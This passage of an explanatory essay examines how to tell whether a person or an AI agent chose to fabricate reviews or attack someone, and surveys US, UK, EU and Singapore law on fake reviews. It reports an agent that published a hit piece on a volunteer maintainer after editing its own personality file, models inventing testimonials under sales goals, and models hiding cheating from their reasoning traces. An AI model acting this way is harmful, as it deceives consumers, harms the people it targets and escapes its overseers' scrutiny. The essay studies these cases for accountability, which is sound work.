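Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average gives a score for how irregular its posting is. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 15 and 0.5 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

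The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people were running them. The check is less convincing than Li suggests, because the paper explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, agents with regular timing return late because their operators must log them in, and in another they return early because they need no such help.

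Timing would be an even poorer guide in a shop. An agent that writes something after each sale will post irregularly even when nobody is operating it, and a seller can order fake reviews and have software post them every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators can schedule promotional posts this way.

Coordination between accounts is better evidence, but only of common control. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. This strongly suggests that one script or a coordinated group controlled all four. A similar burst of five-star reviews would suggest that the reviewers weren't independent, but the controller could be a person, a person's script or an agent with several accounts.

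### A case without complete logs

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to the programming library Matplotlib. The case raised the same question of who chose the tactic, although the post wasn't a review. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

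Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that followed one another too quickly for a person to have written them. The operator's later statement also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. This is good evidence that software wrote the attack, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because an agent would write just as quickly on request. The percentages are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he had no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub.

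The operator's anonymous statement can't replace those logs. In it, the operator denies ordering the attack, but the next clause reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", and a message log would show what the operator actually told the agent. The operator also rotated between several AI models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. So no single AI company would hold the whole record, and anyone re-running the agent would first have to find out which model was active at the time.

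Even the system prompt was ambiguous, because the agent could edit its own personality file. The file contained the line "Don't stand down", which looks like a person's instruction, but the operator said they didn't know when that line had appeared. An investigator who finds "use customer testimonials" in a shop agent's instructions should therefore check the edit history before blaming the seller.

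### Running the same task four ways

Suppose investigators can run the lamp seller's system in a test shop. They give it the same facts about the lamp and the same tools each time, and clear its memory between runs. They count the runs that produce at least one fake review. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Model | Prompt | Runs with a fake, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Before sales training | Build a product page | 20 |
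| Sales goal | Before sales training | Build a page that raises sales | 60 |
| After training | After sales training | Build a page that raises sales | 90 |
| Explicit request | Before sales training | Build a product page and include a made-up customer review | 900 |

Four quantities follow:

- Default rate = neutral rate = 2%
- Effect of the goal = sales-goal rate − neutral rate = 6% − 2% = 4 percentage points
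- Effect of training = after-training rate − sales-goal rate = 9% − 6% = 3 points
- Effect of the request = explicit-request rate − neutral rate = 90% − 2% = 88 points

The trained system's 9% therefore consists of 2 points present by default, 4 from the goal and 3 from training. In that order, they match three of the routes set out for Marta K., which are unrequested fabrication, goal-driven deception and learned deception. The last row matches another of her routes, instructed fabrication.

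Chance affects the smaller differences more. With 1,000 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points for the effect of the goal and 2.3 for the effect of training, so the training effect could be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points.

The 3 points also depend on the prompt, since both models in that comparison were prompted with a sales goal. A fifth condition would run the trained model on the neutral prompt. If it produced 25 fakes, training would have added only half a point without the sales goal, so its main effect would have been to make the model respond more strongly to a request for sales.

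Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Studies by Chen et al. and by Krauß et al. found more deceptive designs when prompts included a business goal, while studies by El and Zou and by Wei et al. found more misleading claims after training. None of these studies ran all four conditions.

Chen and colleagues wrote their business and usability instructions to be similar in length and jargon, so that a difference between the two would reflect what the instructions asked for. An investigator's neutral prompt should also include text of similar length and jargon, which theirs lacked. Their designers initially disagreed a good deal about what counted as deceptive, and had to write a handbook. Investigators should likewise decide before counting whether a bare star rating or a review marked "sample" is a fake.

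### From a rate to a single fake

These rates describe the system and don't show how a particular review came about. Suppose investigators have Marta K.'s review but no messages from the seller. With the invented figures, a model is 15 times as likely to produce a fake when asked for one (90%) as when told only to raise sales (6%). That ratio alone doesn't show that the seller probably asked for a fake.

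The share of fake reviews that sellers requested depends on how many sellers ask for them. Suppose 10,000 sellers each generate one page with the untrained model. If 100 of them request a fake review, they get 90. The other 9,900 ask only for sales and get 594, so 13% of the fakes were requested. If 2,000 sellers request one, the share rises to 79%. Nobody knows how many sellers actually ask, so a seller's messages are better evidence than any test of her software.

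### What zero fakes would show

A test might also find no fakes even if the system occasionally produces them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), so after 300 clean runs the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a company whose software builds 50,000 product pages would publish about 500 with a fake review. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

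The runs have to be independent, and three hundred pages from one agent that remembers its earlier work are closer to a single long run. After announcing higher fees in their market with warrants, Lei and colleagues recorded no false listings, but they ran that version only five times. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs, and the full formula gives a limit of 45%. Even if nearly half of such markets contained a false listing, five runs could still turn up none.

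The explicit-request condition also checks whether the system can and will produce fake reviews. If it produces none even when asked, it may refuse such requests or have no way to publish a review. Zero fakes under the sales goal would then be weak evidence of how that goal affects a system that can and will write them.

### Hints and menus

A seller can ask for fake reviews without saying so. She might tell her agent that "visitors need to see how much people love this lamp" when nobody has bought one. Investigators can measure the sentence's effect by running the agent with and without it. If the agent writes fake reviews in 60 of 1,000 runs without the hint and 400 of 1,000 with it (these numbers are also invented), the hint raised the rate by 34 percentage points. The test can't show what she meant, although her other messages might.

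xAI used this method in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted offensive material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. None of the three asked outright for the behaviour that xAI apologised for. This is the company's own account, but it shows how a record of changes can narrow the search and a re-run can then test individual lines.

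When the agent MJ Rathbun reported comments on its work, its operator usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator suggested no tactic in these replies, but gave up a chance to stop one. Investigators could rerun the agent with an instruction to ask before publishing, and see whether it proposes the same post.

Some prompts list deception among the options, as Lei and colleagues' instructions to their sellers did. Deleting the sentences about false advertising wouldn't fully remove the suggestion, because the function for listing a product had separate fields for its true and its advertised quality. In the interviews, the exploitative answer was also option A in all five questions, so a model that tends to pick the first option would have looked dishonest. Swapping the order would test for that. A shop agent's tools could suggest deception in a similar way,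 for example if one were called "add testimonial" and had a blank field for the customer's name. If the agent filled it in with an invented customer, the model would have chosen to use the tactic, but the tool's designer would have suggested it.

### Leaving the fake up

Investigators need records of what the seller did after she saw the review, because re-running the system can't show this. The records need to cover when she opened the page, whether she approved or edited the review, and what she wrote next. They could show that she knowingly adopted the fake review.

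The Shamblog reports that MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. The operator says they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent "you should act more professional". An operator who had ordered the attack might have kept the agent running, but so might one who approved of it afterwards or was curious about what would happen next.

Tacit approval can also affect later fakes. If the agent keeps notes, it may record that the page with Marta K. sold well and that nobody objected, and then invent ten more customers. Those later fakes would partly result from the seller's silence, even though the first was the agent's idea. Investigators should therefore date each fake and re-run the agent with the notes it had at that point.

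### When the stated reason may be wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues consider these traces useful for every type of cause, but caution that they don't always match the process that produced the action. For example, the lamp agent might write that it added a review because "product pages normally have one". If removing the sales goal cuts fake reviews from 60 to 20 in 1,000 runs, the goal contributed to many of them, even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

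Chen and colleagues asked their models to explain each design because it was often unclear from the finished component how it was supposed to work. The explanations helped, for instance by describing when a sign-up box would appear. But an explanation of what a design does is easier to check than an explanation of why the model chose it, because an investigator can compare the first with the design.

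If a model's written reasoning never mentions deceiving anyone, that is weak evidence that the model did not choose to deceive. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment that found penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious should also ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning.

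## Who is legally responsible when software writes a fake review?

The business that publishes a fake review is usually responsible for it, whether or not it asked for the review, although whether it pays a penalty can depend on what it knew. The software's maker is much harder to hold responsible, at least in the United States, where the FTC settled with one toolmaker in 2024 but cancelled the settlement a year later. There is no documented case of a deployed agent faking a review unasked, so any answer about such an agent must be inferred from rules written with people in mind.

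### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint* of 2024, a user typed a few keywords, picked a tone such as "convincing" and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text of every kind.

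The FTC objected to the details that the tool added. One user asked for a review and entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool made up a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would almost certainly be making false claims.

The FTC also pointed out that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One of them produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds. Another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services, and a third wrote thousands for a business with the same name as the subscriber's email address.

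The complaint made two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. One was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which can be unlawful even if the supplier never deals with consumers. This theory dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothing as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't, and the court held the manufacturer responsible.

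In its other charge, unfairness, the FTC alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, and that the harm to shoppers and honest competitors outweighed any benefit.

Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. In letters to commenters on the settlement, the FTC (2024) wrote that the case was narrow and that merely offering a review generator did not break the law. It also turned down a request to make Rytr keep records of its AI model's training data, which it considered beyond the scope of the case.

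### The case for and against the toolmaker

The FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argues that a product with both honest and dishonest uses is unlawful only if its supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. Without that limit, the theory would also cover pencils, printers and word processors. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view when it did not hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for customers' illegal copying. Earlier in 2024, the FTC itself had dropped a plan to penalise anyone who supplied the means of impersonating a business, and instead proposed a version that required knowledge.

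Ferguson conceded that a tool with no reasonable use except deception would be a different case. But the complaint didn't identify any published review written with Rytr, which would be odd if deception were the tool's only use.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, defended Rytr's tool as a drafting aid. Offering three drafts to compare would make little sense if Rytr expected people to post them unread. Even an invented detail could help an honest reviewer. A dog owner who read the line about reduced shedding might remember that the shedding had got worse and correct the draft.

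The best reply to both dissents is that Rytr, unlike a pencil, supplies the content of the review, such as the story about the dog. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr designed its service so that by far its most likely use was creating misleading reviews. No honest customer needs 39,200 reviews of replica handbags, and Holyoak accepted in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them.

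The dissenters had the stronger case on the evidence, because the FTC had found drafts but no published reviews. They were less convincing on what Rytr had reason to know, since the figures came from its own records. A complaint about Rytr continuing to serve the subscriber with the replica handbags might have been easier to defend than one against the whole tool, but the FTC would still have had to show that someone at Rytr knew, or should have known, about that subscriber.

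### Why the FTC cancelled the order

The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan required the agency to review old orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commission, now chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to set the order aside, and Rytr consented.

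The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which supplying the means of deception may be unlawful:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

The FTC now found that its own complaint fitted none of them. Rytr's tool had honest uses, and the complaint never alleged that the company knew of any unlawful use. The order also states that the complaint did not accuse Rytr itself of creating any marketing material. This is hard to reconcile with the unfairness charge, which alleged that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews".

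The two versions of the Rytr case differ on who is the author of text that software writes on request, and the order contains no argument on the point. The question would matter more for a website generator that adds testimonials nobody asked for. Holyoak stressed that Rytr's users chose the tone and decided whether a review would be favourable. A shop owner who asked only for a web page made neither choice, so the generator's maker looks more like a supplier of deceptive material, although the Rytr case doesn't decide whether it is one.

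The order reflects the FTC's current position, but no judge tested either theory because Rytr agreed to both the settlement and its cancellation. A toolmaker that knows what its customers are doing is still at risk in the third situation, and a later commission could take a broader view of liability.

When it announced the reversal, the FTC promised to keep pursuing people who use AI to break the law. It sent its ten warning letters about fake reviews the same day. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the two actions together signal a shift from the tools that could produce fake reviews to the businesses that publish them.

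### What the review rule adds to Section 5

The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024, after the Rytr complaint, which relied only on Section 5. Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024) notes that the rule has no AI-specific requirements but applies to AI-generated reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Consumer Reviews* (2024) gives such reviews as an example of reviews by someone who doesn't exist. The FTC limited the ban to material misrepresentations, partly to avoid outlawing virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that promote products.

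The core of the rule is three bans on fake reviews, with different requirements about what the business knew.

| A business may not | What it must have known |
|---|---|
| Write, create or sell a fake review or testimonial | No requirement stated |
| Buy a fake review, or spread a fake testimonial, about itself or what it sells | It knew or should have known |
| Obtain a fake review for an outside site from its officers, managers, employees or agents, or their immediate relatives | It knew or should have known |

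The rule also bans certain undisclosed reviews by insiders, groundless legal threats against reviewers, and payment for reviews that must be positive or negative.

A business "should have known" a review was fake if it ignored clear warning signs. The FTC's examples include purchased reviews that arrive too soon after a sale or describe the wrong product. A business that writes a testimonial for someone to give needs a reasonable basis for believing it is true of that person. But the FTC did not require businesses to investigate every purchased review, and a business is not liable merely because it has no monitoring programme.

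A business faces civil penalties only if it knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule. The knowledge requirement gives the warning letters some practical force, because a company that has received one would struggle to claim that it had never heard of the rule.

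Section 5 doesn't require intent, because its test for deception is the likely effect on shoppers. Ferguson notes in his dissent that the FTC also doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was fooled. Knowledge does matter for some other defendants, such as company directors. A director is personally liable only if they had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had the authority to control it.

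### Who answers for Marta K.?

Suppose the lamp seller's website generator adds Marta K.'s testimonial and the seller publishes the page without reading it. The seller can't use the rule's exemption for hosting reviews, because the FTC treats a business that puts testimonials on its own website as spreading them. The page misleads shoppers even if the seller didn't know about the testimonial, so it meets the Section 5 test.

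Under the rule, the seller's liability depends on what she should have known. If her shop has never sold a lamp, every testimonial on its page must be false. If it has sold a thousand, Marta K. could be a real customer, but the seller never collected any testimonials and so has no basis for publishing one. The FTC has said it would be unreasonable to hold a company liable if it had no reason to know that a testimonial was false. A seller who didn't read her own page seems unlikely to qualify for that protection, though this too is an inference.

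The rule is less clear if her sales agent posts the review on an outside site without being asked. The ban on spreading fakes applies to testimonials, not to reviews on a platform. The ban on buying reviews doesn't apply either, because she didn't buy this one. The third ban mentions "agents", but it concerns reviews obtained from company insiders, and nothing in the FTC's explanation suggests that it meant to include software.

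That leaves the ban on writing or creating fake reviews. The FTC reads "create" broadly enough to cover a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review. But the business in that example knows the review is fake. The lamp seller could argue that the agent, not she, created Marta K. A court would probably reject this, since otherwise any firm could avoid the ban by giving the job to software.

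She might also compare the agent to an affiliate, an outside marketer who earns commission on sales. Ferguson explains that under Section 5, a company answers for an affiliate's deception only if it knows about the deception and either takes part or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. But an affiliate is a separate person or firm that the FTC can pursue, while the agent is the seller's own software. If she weren't responsible for it, perhaps nobody would be. Even if the comparison succeeded, it would no longer help her once she found the review and left it up.

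| Situation | Likely result in the US | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A seller asks a chatbot for a fake review and posts it | Breach of Section 5 and the rule, with penalties possible | Settled |
| A shop with no customers publishes a generator's testimonials | Breach of both, with penalties if the circumstances imply knowledge | The rules are settled, but applying them to a generator is inference |
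| A seller's agent posts a fake on an outside site unasked | Probably a breach of both, with penalties unlikely until the seller has reason to know | Inference |
| A toolmaker doesn't know that customers are faking reviews | No breach if the tool has honest uses | The FTC's current view, untested in court |
| A toolmaker knows and keeps supplying the customer | Probably a breach of Section 5 | Supported by older cases, but not by one about AI |

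The rule itself may not reach a toolmaker like Rytr, because an unpublished draft on a subscriber's screen doesn't count as a consumer review.

### The status of asking only happy customers

The rule doesn't ban a business from requesting reviews only from customers it believes are happy. Two of the rule's bans exempt general requests sent to large groups of buyers, and a business that selects customers this way loses that exemption. But those bans cover only fake or false reviews, so an honest five-star review from a happy customer doesn't violate them.

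The rule's ban on suppressing reviews doesn't seem to apply either, because the shop hasn't hidden a review that nobody requested or wrote. Section 5 could still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC FAQs on Consumer Review Testimonials Rule* (2024), which summarises answers from FTC staff, stresses that conduct outside the rule can still be unfair or deceptive, such as making negative reviews hard to find. A shop would therefore be taking a risk if it advertised its selected 4.6 stars as the verdict of "our customers". Section 5 doesn't require intent, so saying that an algorithm had found the tactic would be a weak defence.

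### Singapore, the UK and the EU

In Singapore, the man behind BuyReviewSG admitted aiding and abetting his clients' unfair practices. American law would probably treat him as a seller of fake reviews, since the FTC has said that the ban on selling them generally covers brokers. He organised the posting and knew what his clients were buying, which the FTC never alleged of Rytr. Singapore's Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act applies to people who knowingly aid an unfair practice, so a case there against a company like Rytr would also depend on what the company knew.

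British law is stricter on publishers. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews. It also bans publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. A lamp seller who never checked her generated page could break the law through that failure alone, whatever she knew about Marta K. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, and it opened five investigations under this law in March 2026.

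The same Act bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews. The ban doesn't mention the supplier's knowledge, so a toolmaker like Rytr may be at greater legal risk in Britain than in the United States. A court might still interpret the ban more narrowly to protect general-purpose chatbots.

Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited traders from submitting false reviews to promote products, or commissioning "another legal or natural person" to do so. It also bars them from claiming that reviews come from real buyers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. An AI agent is not a legal or natural person, so a shop can't "commission" a review from one in the directive's sense. To apply the ban to a review that an agent posted unasked, an authority would have to argue that the shop itself submitted it. That seems a natural reading when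 the agent acts through the shop's systems and on its behalf, but the directive's wording predates such agents and doesn't settle the point.
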